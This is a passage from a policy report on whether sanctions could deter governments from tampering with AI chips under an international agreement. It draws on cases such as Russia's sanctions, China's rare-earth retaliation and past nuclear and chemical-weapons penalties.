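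Scholars who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, largely accepted his argument about sanctions. But many countries that depend on American trade and aid also rely on American protection, which gives them less need for nuclear weapons. A decline in new nuclear programmes among them could therefore reflect either the threat of sanctions or that protection.

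Miller's findings support announcing the penalty for chip tampering early and in detail. A Gulf state that relies on American chips, banks and weapons would know it had much to lose by tampering. China depends far less on the United States, and if it had already built a secret data centre, sanctions would probably come too late to make it stop.

The rule should also specify how the penalty ends, so that a violator has a reason to comply. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a government makes a deal over its nuclear programme, even if other disputes continue.

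### Russia since 2022

Russia is the best recent test of heavy sanctions on a large economy. The United States and its allies threatened it with severe sanctions for weeks before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but the threat did not prevent the invasion.

Within days, Western governments froze about $300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, nearly half its reserves. Most of this was in securities held through Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps and transfers such assets for banks. Russia still owned the assets but couldn't sell them or collect the income, because Euroclear could no longer carry out the central bank's orders.

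Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the following month that nobody predicting sanctions could have imagined the freeze. He had reason to exaggerate, but if he was right, the freeze did nothing to deter the invasion.

The freeze has at least lasted. EU governments originally had to renew it unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. In December 2025 they made it open-ended, so it now continues unless they act to end it. Snapback reversed the default in much the same way.

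The damage to the wider economy came slowly. The table uses official Russian figures, except for 2026, where it uses an IMF forecast from January and the government's budget plan. Both predate the war with Iran, which began in February and raised oil prices.

| Year | Economic growth | Federal oil and gas revenue, trillion roubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 6% | 9.1 |
| 2022 | About −1% | 11.6 |
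| 2023 | About 4% | 8.8 |
| 2024 | Over 4% | 11.1 |
| 2025 | About 1% | 8.5 |
| 2026 | Under 1%, forecast | 8.9, planned |

Russia's oil and gas revenue rose in the first year because the invasion drove up prices and Europe kept buying. The EU stopped most seaborne imports of Russian crude only in December 2022. It also joined the G7 in a price cap, under which Western companies could ship or insure Russian oil only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The sanctioning countries wanted to reduce Russia's income without removing its oil from the market, because a shortage would have hurt them too. Russia bought old tankers, found other insurers and sold most of its crude to India and China, usually at a discount. The United States did not put full sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, the two largest Russian oil companies, until October 2025.

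Hufbauer and colleagues advise against gradual pressure because it gives the target time to adapt and find other partners. In their data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones lasted 8.4, though part of that gap is because governments seldom lift sanctions that aren't working.

The published version of the database paper, *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (2025), used trade figures up to 2023 and found that sanctions had reduced trade between Russia and the sanctioning countries by a relatively small amount on average.

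Whether the sanctions on Russia worked depends on their aim. They did not change Russian policy, since Russia was still fighting four years later. Russia's growth in 2022 was about four percentage points below the 2.8% that the IMF had forecast before the war. In the successful cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, sanctions reduced the target's output by 3.3% on average. Russia's first-year loss was as large as losses that had moved other governments, but its leaders cared more about Ukraine. Military spending then raised growth in 2023 and 2024, which makes the economy look healthier than it was for ordinary Russians.

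Sanctions did more to achieve the second aim, reducing Russia's capability. Russia kept getting restricted electronics through China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russian imports of goods used on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. But Russia paid more for restricted goods. Researchers at the Bank of Finland estimated that Chinese exporters raised their prices for these goods by 87% for Russian customers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for others. Russia therefore got fewer goods for its money, though enough to continue the war.

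AI chips got through as well. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers of a type that holds eight top AI processors from Nvidia or AMD. The shipments were worth about $300 million, or $270,000 a server, which is close to the normal price, though customs declarations may leave out part of what the buyer paid. If all the servers were fully equipped, they held nearly 8,900 processors. If these ran as fast as H100s, they could finish the banned training run from the broken-seals example in little more than a day.

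The third aim, deterring others, is the hardest to judge. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a statistical study by Petrescu (2007), which found that sanctions on one party to a military conflict modestly reduced the chance that it or similar countries would start another within five years. The sanctions on Russia may also make other governments more cautious. But those governments have now seen what to prepare for, and a country that expects its reserves to be frozen can move them beforehand.

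### What size changes

In 80% of the cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the sanctioning side's economy was more than ten times as large as the target's, and in half it was more than 100 times as large. The table compares Russia and China in 2021, the last year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The sanctioning side in the table is the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada.

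| Measure, 2021 | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world output | 2% | 18% |
| Share of world goods exports | 2% | 15% |
| Sanctioning side's output as a multiple of the target's | 28 | 3 |
| Share of the target's goods trade done with the sanctioning side | About 45% | About 35% |
| Share of EU goods imports that came from the target | 7–8% | 22% |
| Share of US goods imports that came from the target | 1% | 18% |

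Sanctions can succeed against large economies. Hufbauer and colleagues found that they worked about a third of the time even where the sanctioning economy was less than ten times the size of the target's. Some of those successes date from the world wars, and others relied on control of a strategic commodity or of finance. During the Suez crisis of 1956, for instance, the United States threatened to deny Britain the credit it needed to support the pound, and Britain withdrew its troops from Egypt. Pape attributes the withdrawal mainly to a Soviet nuclear threat, though many historians give more weight to the pressure on the pound. Britain was also a democracy and a close American ally, and sanctions succeed more often against democracies and allies. Hufbauer and colleagues warn against expecting sanctions to work as well on a very large country that is strong, stable, hostile and autocratic.

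China also has a lot of trade to lose. In the successful attempts at major policy change or military weakening, the target did about 35% of its trade with the sanctioning side, about the same as China's share in the table. Russia's share was higher, but Russia could turn to China for machinery and electronics, and China would have no comparable supplier to turn to. China could buy more energy and food from Russia and others, but no group of willing buyers could quickly replace the American, European and Japanese markets. However, China makes far more of what it needs than Russia does, with advanced chips as the main exception.

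The biggest difference between sanctioning Russia and sanctioning China is the cost to the countries imposing the sanctions. If those countries lost a dollar for every dollar the target lost, cutting Russia's output by 3% would cost them 0.1% of their own. Cutting China's by 3% would cost them about 1%, or more than $500 billion a year, before any Chinese retaliation. A 2023 study by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group estimated that the fullest sanctions on China in a crisis over Taiwan would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at risk. American dependence on China has fallen since 2021, but China still supplied about 13% of US goods imports in 2024, far more than Russia ever did.

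Such costs help explain why governments have been cautious. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions that an essay in Cato Unbound describes as mild. The essay groups them with measures that satisfied public anger but that informed officials did not expect to change the target's policies. Their failure is weak evidence of how heavy sanctions would affect China, but it suggests that r would be low for heavy sanctions.

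A narrower penalty would be easier to impose but would hurt less. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20% for most targeted ones, such as bans on selling luxury goods.

A threat to give up $500 billion over tampering with 300 processors worth $9 million would not be credible. The members of an agreement could instead each deposit money with a neutral institution and forfeit it if found to have tampered. If a secretly trained model were worth $1 billion to a government, inspectors caught four violations in five, and half of those led to forfeiture, the deposit would have to exceed $2.5 billion for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. That is less than 0.1% of China's foreign reserves, and the other members would lose almost no trade by taking it. They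 would still need a way to find a member guilty of tampering without that member's consent.

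## How a sanctioned state can retaliate

If the United States and its allies punished China over tampered chips, China could withhold materials that their factories need, and they would then lose more than the trade they chose to give up. When a sanctioned state restricts something that few others sell, factories run short and their owners press their government for relief. Officials may then soften the penalty or lift it early. If they expect the shortage, they may never impose the penalty.

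In the earlier worked example, a 50% chance of a penalty after detection gave the tamperer an expected loss of 120 units, more than the gain of 100. If fear of retaliation halves that chance, the expected loss drops to 60 and tampering becomes worthwhile. Ending a penalty early can weaken deterrence as much. A penalty that would cause a loss of 300 units over a full year causes a loss of only 33 if officials lift it after 40 days, which is how long the United States kept its 2025 curbs on chip-design software.

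### Three rounds of mineral controls

On 2 December 2024 the United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and put 140 more companies on its Entity List. China responded the next day with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Manufacturers use gallium in fast chips and lasers, germanium in infrared lenses, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. China produced about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium, about 60% of its germanium and roughly half of its mined antimony.

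The ban caused no serious shortage. China had required licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023, and its customs data showed no direct shipments of either metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024. American buyers had therefore already found other routes. Antimony kept arriving through Thailand and Mexico. The US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of its output. The US government kept its December controls and added more in January.

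Rare earths gave China a much stronger hold. These are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets in car motors, wind turbines, weapons and data-centre equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, calculates that in 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the magnets. (The IEA advises governments on energy supply and has no connection with the nuclear inspectors of the IAEA.)

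On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Licences took weeks to obtain, and many manufacturers held little stock. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan on 26 May, 52 days after the controls began. Exports recovered over the following months as China granted licences.

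On 9 October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls. It also said it would require licences for goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value or if they relied on Chinese rare-earth technology. The United States had used the same approach to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. Chinese officials would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The IEA estimated that full implementation would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, and that the United States and Europe could each lose more than $1.5 trillion. This is an upper bound, since China said it would license civilian uses.

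| American step | China's response | Days between | Time to factory stoppages | What Washington then gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory ban and 140 listings, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | 1 | No serious shortage | None of those controls |
| New tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | 2 | About seven weeks | Most of the tariff increase, then the chip-design software curbs |
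| Affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | Wider rare-earth rules | 10 | None, because China suspended most of the rules before they took effect | The affiliates rule |

China could respond within days because retaliation doesn't require an inspection, a finding or a vote. How well the retaliation worked depended on how soon factories would stop. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Joe Biden was about to leave office when China imposed the first ban, while Trump wanted a trade deal.

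### What the United States gave up

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for chip design software. On 23 May 2025 BIS began telling them to stop selling it to China without a licence. China provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's. BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July.

Rare earths clearly played a part in this. American officials thought China was delaying export licences despite the two governments' May truce. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in June that the United States would lift its own restrictions as the minerals arrived. But Washington had imposed the software curbs largely as a bargaining tool, so lifting them isn't strong evidence that it would abandon a penalty for a proven violation.

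The causes are harder to separate in the case of Nvidia's H20 chip. The United States blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Lutnick linked the reversal to the talks over magnets. But Jensen Huang had lobbied against the ban and met Trump a few days earlier, and some officials argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Any of these might have been enough to cause the reversal.

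The affiliates rule was the larger concession. It extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security (2025)), which stopped a banned company from buying through such a subsidiary. Any supply cutoff for governed chips would need to close the same loophole. The rule lasted 42 days. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the United States suspended it for a year in exchange for China suspending its new rare-earth rules, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that the Treasury Secretary announced the suspension in a television interview, although BIS had written the rule.

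Retaliation is the best explanation for that trade, but the truce also covered other matters. China agreed to resume buying American soybeans. It had stopped that autumn, which hurt farmers in states that had voted for Trump. The United States halved a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl. Exporters, who had complained that they couldn't trace the owners of every customer, would have wanted relief even if China had done nothing.

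### A truce renewed for two months

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but both governments extended it to 10 January 2027. China kept its October 2025 mineral controls, part of its tariffs and its measures against 27 listed American firms on hold, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). BIS extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date, DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported. China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, though it still forbids sales to American military users, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

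*Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026) points out that the truce never covered the April 2025 licences. They still restrict yttrium, which chipmakers and jet-engine manufacturers need. In November 2026, yttrium cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China.

China also gains leverage by keeping its promises slowly. Rare-earth shipments in November were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official quoted in the same article, said Beijing had learned to fulfil its side of a bargain step by step. A delayed export licence is harder to condemn than an open ban, because officials can say they are still checking the buyer.

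None of this stopped the United States from restricting Chinese companies' access to rented AI chips on 16 November. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, but a week later it extended the suspension of its gallium ban. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that renewed rare-earth controls would destroy a truce that China needed to prevent further American restrictions. A state's ability to retaliate therefore makes a penalty less likely but does not rule it out, particularly when a scandal like the one at Nvidia makes inaction politically damaging at home.

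### Nexperia and the American chip companies

China can also pressure a country that helps the United States. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that cars use by the hundred. Wingtech was on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia too. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

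On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took power over Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended him a week later. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Those operations packaged about 70% of the company's chips, and on 28 October Honda stopped a factory in Mexico because it lacked the chips.

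China began granting exemptions after the Busan summit, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. The court's suspension of the chief executive stayed in place, so China got only part of what it wanted. The episode is still a warning to any small country that might join a chip penalty, because the Netherlands faced angry carmakers within weeks and relief depended largely on a bargain between two other governments.

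Chinese regulators have also acted directly against American chip companies. In May 2023 they barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory, and Micron later decided to stop supplying server chips to Chinese data centres. In December 2024, a week after new American export controls, the regulators opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. In September 2025, as trade talks began in Madrid, they announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia and an anti-dumping case over American analogue chips. They began investigating Qualcomm in October. After the Busan meeting, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

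China has also imposed purchasing bans. In September 2025, a few weeks after summoning Nvidia over the H20, its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Such bans also help Chinese chipmakers, so they probably have more than one purpose.

Threatening Nvidia's Chinese sales gives the company a reason to lobby against American controls, but a purchasing ban weakens that reason because it leaves Nvidia with less to protect. An investigation is more useful as retaliation because China can keep it open for years and close it in exchange for a concession.

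### What retaliation costs

China loses little revenue by withholding rare earths and magnets, because these exports bring in only a few billion dollars a year, far less than the value of the production they support abroad. The larger risk is that the other side escalates. After China announced its October 2025 rules, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and new limits on software. China has more to lose from those measures than from lost magnet sales.

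Restrictions also give customers a reason to find other suppliers. China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, and Japanese industry responded by redesigning its products. The IEA says that Japan's total demand for rare earths is now 30% lower than in 2010. This reduced China's leverage but did not end it, because Japan still buys most of its rare earths from China. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses. Chinese customs data show no exports to Japan that year of dysprosium or terbium oxide, which are used in heat-resistant magnets, according to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026).

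Other governments have pledged money for alternatives. According to the IEA's July 2026 outlook for critical minerals, advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public finance in 2025, more than four times the 2023 total, but they have yet to pay out much of it. New American projects and higher output in Malaysia have slightly reduced China's share of refining. The table shows how much remains to be done.

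| Stage | China's share, 2024 | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing non-Chinese plants could meet, with planned expansions | Further growth needed to meet it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | About 50% | 2 times |
| Refining | 91% | About 25% | 4 times |
| Magnets | 94% | Under 20% | 6 times |

Western supply is furthest behind for heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The West produces and separates almost none of them. The Australian company Lynas has separated small amounts in Malaysia since 2025, but it doesn't expect to produce yttrium, another heavy rare earth, until 2028. At the end of September 2026, dysprosium oxide cost about 16 times as much in Europe as in China, partly because American buyers were preparing for a Pentagon ban on magnets containing Chinese material, which takes effect in January 2027.

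China can also hurt its new competitors by restricting exports to them or undercutting their prices. In June 2026, two weeks after the United States added companies to its list of Chinese military firms, China restricted exports to ten American companies. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*, they included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are building an American supply chain. After the last rare-earth boom ended in 2012, low-priced Chinese supply drove many producers outside China out of business. To prevent a repeat, the Pentagon now guarantees MP Materials $110 a kilogram for its main product.

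The IEA estimates that meeting all rare earth demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. China's control of the supply should therefore weaken considerably by the mid-2030s if governments keep paying, but a chip agreement signed before 2030 would have to work while China still had most of that control.

### Making a chip penalty hold

High prices alone would rarely force a government to retreat. The IEA calculates that if rare earths tripled in price, a car would cost 0.1% more. At 16 times the price, it would cost about 0.75% more, or $300 on a $40,000 car. But factories stop when they can't get rare earths at all, so stockpiles are the quickest defence.

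The IEA estimates that countries outside China could stockpile a year's worth of their exposed imports of magnet rare earths, including finished magnets, for a net cost of about $200 million a year. Covering 11 high-risk minerals would cost less than $900 million, under 0.2% of the $500 billion that broad sanctions on China might cost. Stockpiling would cost more at late-2026 prices, and Chinese officials can refuse licences for orders that look like stockpiling, so governments would have to build reserves gradually and well before any dispute.

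A stockpile of the supplies China could withhold should last longer than the penalty. If China cut those supplies by 80%, a stockpile equal to a year's use would last 15 months, so a 12-month cutoff of chips could run its full course before factories closed. Chinese officials would know this when they considered retaliating. If the stockpile lasted only three months, they would know how long they had to hold out.

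Allies would also need to share their stocks. In August 2026, *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (Smith, 2026) reported that Chinese shipments of yttrium to the United States were rising while Japan's supply was drying up. China could respond to a chip penalty in the same way, by supplying countries that stayed out and cutting off one that took part. IEA members already release oil reserves together, most recently in March 2026, when the war in the Middle East led to their largest release ever. They have also held an exercise on a rare-earth disruption (IEA). A minerals reserve could work similarly, with a fund to compensate companies that China singled out. Governments should agree on each country's share beforehand, because a country that has just lost its supply of magnets would be in a poor position to negotiate.

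Fixing the penalty in advance would give companies less opportunity to lobby, but only if officials couldn't easily undo it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the affiliates rule returns automatically when its suspension ends unless the government extends the suspension, which BIS did in November 2026 with another notice. A president can also spare a single offender, as Trump did with ZTE. If lifting a chip penalty early required a vote in Congress, the penalty would be harder to trade for minerals or soybeans. Such a trade might be harder still after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Guo Shan of Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the result had left Trump less room to deliver what he promised. An international agreement could instead require the other punishing states to consent before a penalty is lifted early.

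The rule could also extend the cutoff by however long the offender retaliates. If the offender withheld minerals for five months of a 12-month cutoff, the cutoff would last 17 months. To protect an innocent party, a review panel should be able to end the cutoff early if new evidence showed that a contractor had broken the seals by accident, but not in return for an offer of more dysprosium.

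## Whether a permanent Security Council member would be punished

The United States and China could withstand many penalties through economic weight alone. As permanent members of the UN Security Council, along with Britain, France and Russia, they can also veto sanctions on themselves or on a friendly country. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but that rule doesn't cover sanctions or force, and members have largely ignored it even where it applies.

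The five permanent members are the only nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. Unlike the treaty's other members, they accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily. Each offers the agency a list of sites, and the agency inspects a few of them. A chip agreement that copied this division would exempt the United States and China from mandatory inspections, though together they have received about 82% of the AI computing power added since 2022.

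### Nicaragua's judgment

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. The CIA had laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours, and the US government was supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The United States denied that the court had jurisdiction and withdrew from the case after the court ruled that it did. In June 1986 the court ruled in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* that the mining and the arming of the Contras were illegal and that the United States owed compensation.

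That October, five countries put a draft resolution to the UN Security Council (1986). It called for "full and immediate compliance" and asked the Secretary-General to report on progress, but included no penalty. Eleven of the 15 members voted for it and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it, as Security Council Report's *S/18428* records. The General Assembly then passed a similar, non-binding resolution by 94 votes to three.

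Congress had meanwhile approved another $100 million for the Contras. It let their military aid lapse in 1988, after a scandal in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the profits to the Contras. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, on better terms with Washington, dropped the claim for compensation. Nicaragua still depended on American politicians to change American policy, even though it had a ruling from the world's highest court, which is more than most victims of chip tampering could hope for.

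### Russia's nerve agents

The veto applies only in the Security Council, so other governments can still punish a permanent member themselves, and Russia has twice tested whether they would.

On 4 March 2018, Russian agents poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, later died from the same poison. Gittleson (2018), in *27 countries pledge to kick out Russian diplomats over poisoning of ex-spy*, reports that by the end of March Britain, 27 other countries and NATO had ordered out at least 152 Russian diplomats. The United States expelled 60 of them. Russia, which denied involvement, expelled similar numbers in return.

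American sanctions came more slowly. A 1991 law requires them once the government finds that a country has used chemical weapons, and the State Department made that finding about Russia in August 2018. The first round restricted aid, arms sales and sensitive exports, with waivers for areas such as aviation safety and space cooperation. The law required a second round within three months unless Russia gave assurances and allowed inspections. President Trump delayed the second round for nine months and imposed it only under pressure from both parties in Congress, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Second Round of U.S. Sanctions on Russia*. It let American banks keep lending to the Russian government in roubles but not in other currencies.

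In August 2020, a year after that second round, Russian agents used Novichok on the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The EU imposed sanctions in October. The United States waited until March 2021 and again waived some of its penalties, according to *Russia* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing. In September 2021 it added a ban on importing certain Russian firearms, which was unlikely to deter a government that had twice used a nerve agent.

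Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain and four other European governments announced that laboratory tests had found epibatidine, a frog toxin, in samples from his body. They also doubted that Russia had destroyed all its chemical weapons, according to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026). Britain sanctioned the whole of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, only in December 2025, almost eight years after the Novichok attack in Salisbury. It did so on the day a public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack, the Jersey Evening Post's *UK sanctions GRU after Putin found morally responsible for Novichok death* (2025) reported.

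Russia fared worse at the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, where nobody has a veto. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end an investigation that assigned blame for chemical attacks in Syria. In June 2018, three months after the Salisbury poisoning, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff assign blame. In 2019 they added Novichok agents to the chemical weapons treaty's list of controlled chemicals, with Russia's agreement.

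In November 2023 Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, falling one vote short of the 66 it needed. It has not won a seat since, and its support fell to 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in 2026, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. But Russia probably lost more votes over the war in Ukraine than over the poisonings. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributes the first defeat to both the invasion and the chemical weapons violations. Russia remains a member of the OPCW and can still vote in its Conference.

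### Missiles for Pakistan

The United States punished China by withholding technology, which is closer to what a chip supplier might do. In the early 1990s, Chinese companies sold Pakistan parts for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. The sales broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that restrict missile exports. China did not belong to the group, but American law provided for sanctions anyway.

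| Sanctions | How long they lasted | What China promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | About nine months | To follow the regime's guidelines | More M-11 parts reached Pakistan |
| August 1993 | About 14 months | To export no ground-to-ground missiles covered by the regime | Reports of further M-11 shipments until 1996 |
| November 2000 | Waived at once | To stop helping others build nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export controls | Another transfer to Pakistan |
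| September 2001 | Still in force a year later | Nothing new | China published the export controls in August 2002 |

The 1991 penalties were supposed to last at least two years, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*. When the United States agreed to lift the second set in October 1994, Wolfsthal (1994) remarked in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* that history had repeated itself. *Chinese Proliferation Cases* (1997), a list by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, records M-11 missiles or components going to Pakistan from September 1994, so shipments may have continued while the two governments were making the deal.

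American companies had reasons to want the sanctions lifted. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Hughes, for example, built satellites that its customers launched on Chinese rockets, usually more cheaply than on Western ones. Officials could also choose the charge. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kan, 1996) records that in both early cases they found that China had sold missile components. A finding that it had sold complete missiles would have triggered heavier penalties. An agreement on chips could also tempt officials to choose the lesser charge if it set a severe penalty for tampering and a light one for poor maintenance.

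The pressure had some effect. China's promises became more specific each time, and after 11 years it had published rules that its own companies could be held to. It was then preparing for President Jiang Zemin's visit to President George W. Bush's ranch (Congressional Research Service, 2002), so it may have wanted a successful summit as much as an end to the sanctions.

### India, Pakistan and usefulness

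A state without a veto can also escape lasting punishment if a great power needs its help. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan did so about two weeks later. Neither had joined the NPT, but American law still required the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to them, and to oppose many international loans.

Congress made the first exemption within two months, protecting the credit that helped American farmers sell wheat to Pakistan. That autumn it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year (Arms Control Association, *Confrontation and Retreat*, 2000). In 1999 it gave the president lasting authority to remove the rest, and Bush did so on 22 September 2001, 11 days after the terrorist attacks on the United States.

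India and Pakistan both kept their nuclear weapons, yet the United States lifted its sanctions on them. *Out of the blacklist* (2001), an article in the Indian magazine Frontline, called this a reward for supporting the United States against the Taliban. That explains Pakistan's relief better than India's. According to the Arms Control Association, the Bush administration had already wanted to lift the sanctions on India but was waiting until it decided what to do about Pakistan, and the September 11 attacks settled that decision. India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, said that apart from some defence supplies the "sanctions had no meaning" for the economy.

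Besides relief, India later gained access to foreign reactors and fuel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, had formed in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974. Its rules barred members from selling reactors and fuel to states outside the NPT that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India. In return, India opened more civilian reactors to inspection and repeated its promise not to test. Pakistan received no exemption. It was less useful to Washington as a counterweight to China, and the head of its uranium programme, A. Q. Khan, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

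For chips, this record matters most for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which are too small to threaten the United States but valuable as customers and hosts for data centres. Such a government might expect a real penalty that is lifted early.

### If China tampered

Roberts saw some hope for enforcement in 2001 because the worst violators were isolated states, not peers of the great powers. With governed chips, the most important violator would probably be a great power.

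China could veto any UN response to its tampering, but the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are best placed to punish it and don't need the UN to do so. They could agree on a supply cutoff in one meeting and carry it out under their own laws.

They have already used much of this power for other reasons, however, and China can withhold rare earths in response. The response to the Salisbury attack is a fair guide to which penalties a coalition would still find easy to impose. More than two dozen governments expelled Russian diplomats within weeks of that attack on an ally's territory, but the expulsions required little sacrifice and Russia could match them. Tampering in a Chinese data centre would cause no visible injuries, and much of the evidence might be secret. The United States would probably add the responsible laboratory to its Entity List and expel some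 officials. Its allies might join in the expulsions and argue about any other penalties.

Any heavier penalty would also have to last. If the five governments announced a two-year cutoff that would make China lose 300 units, but lifted it after nine months in return for a promise, as the United States did in 1992, China would lose about 113 units. With a four-in-five chance of being caught and a one-in-two chance of facing the cutoff once caught, China's expected loss would be 45 units, less than half of the 100 it would gain by tampering.

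### If the United States tampered

China could respond to American tampering by lifting its own limits or restricting minerals, without anyone's permission. American allies have more power over the chip supply, through TSMC and ASML, but far less freedom to use it. North American customers provide more than two thirds of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. South Korea and Japan rely on American troops, and the Netherlands on NATO. ASML also relies on San Diego, where it makes the light sources for its machines. It is hard to imagine any of these governments cutting off supply unless it already believed that the United States had become a threat to its survival.

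Allies have made the United States back down over smaller matters. In March 2002 Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that Bush needed for re-election. He lifted his tariffs in December 2003, before the EU imposed its own. The EU's threat was credible because a neutral panel had authorised the penalty and the EU could afford it. The United States has since crippled the appeals system that produced the ruling. Bush was also only giving up a favour to steelmakers, whereas a president who ordered chip tampering would probably think that national security depended on it.

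The EU can also fine American companies. When it fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation. Such a fine might deter a company acting alone, but a company acting on its government's orders could expect that government to defend it.

That leaves Americans themselves to punish their government. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Congress eventually stopped arming the Contras, but it had funded them even after the court ruled against the United States. An employee who revealed secret tampering might cause a scandal, and Congress could then investigate and cut off funding, but a foreign government could hardly count on this when deciding whether to trust an agreement.

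### Binding a powerful state in advance

A great power is easier to bind before it has a reason to cheat. One way is to stop it from voting on its own case. How much this helps depends on the rest of the voting rule:

| Council | Rule for finding a violation | What the accused needs to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Two members | Consensus, accused votes | Only its own vote |
| Two members | Accused excluded | Cannot block, so the other member decides alone |
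| Nine members | Consensus, accused excluded | One friend |
| Nine members | Two thirds, accused votes | Three friends |
| Nine members | Two thirds, accused excluded | Three friends |

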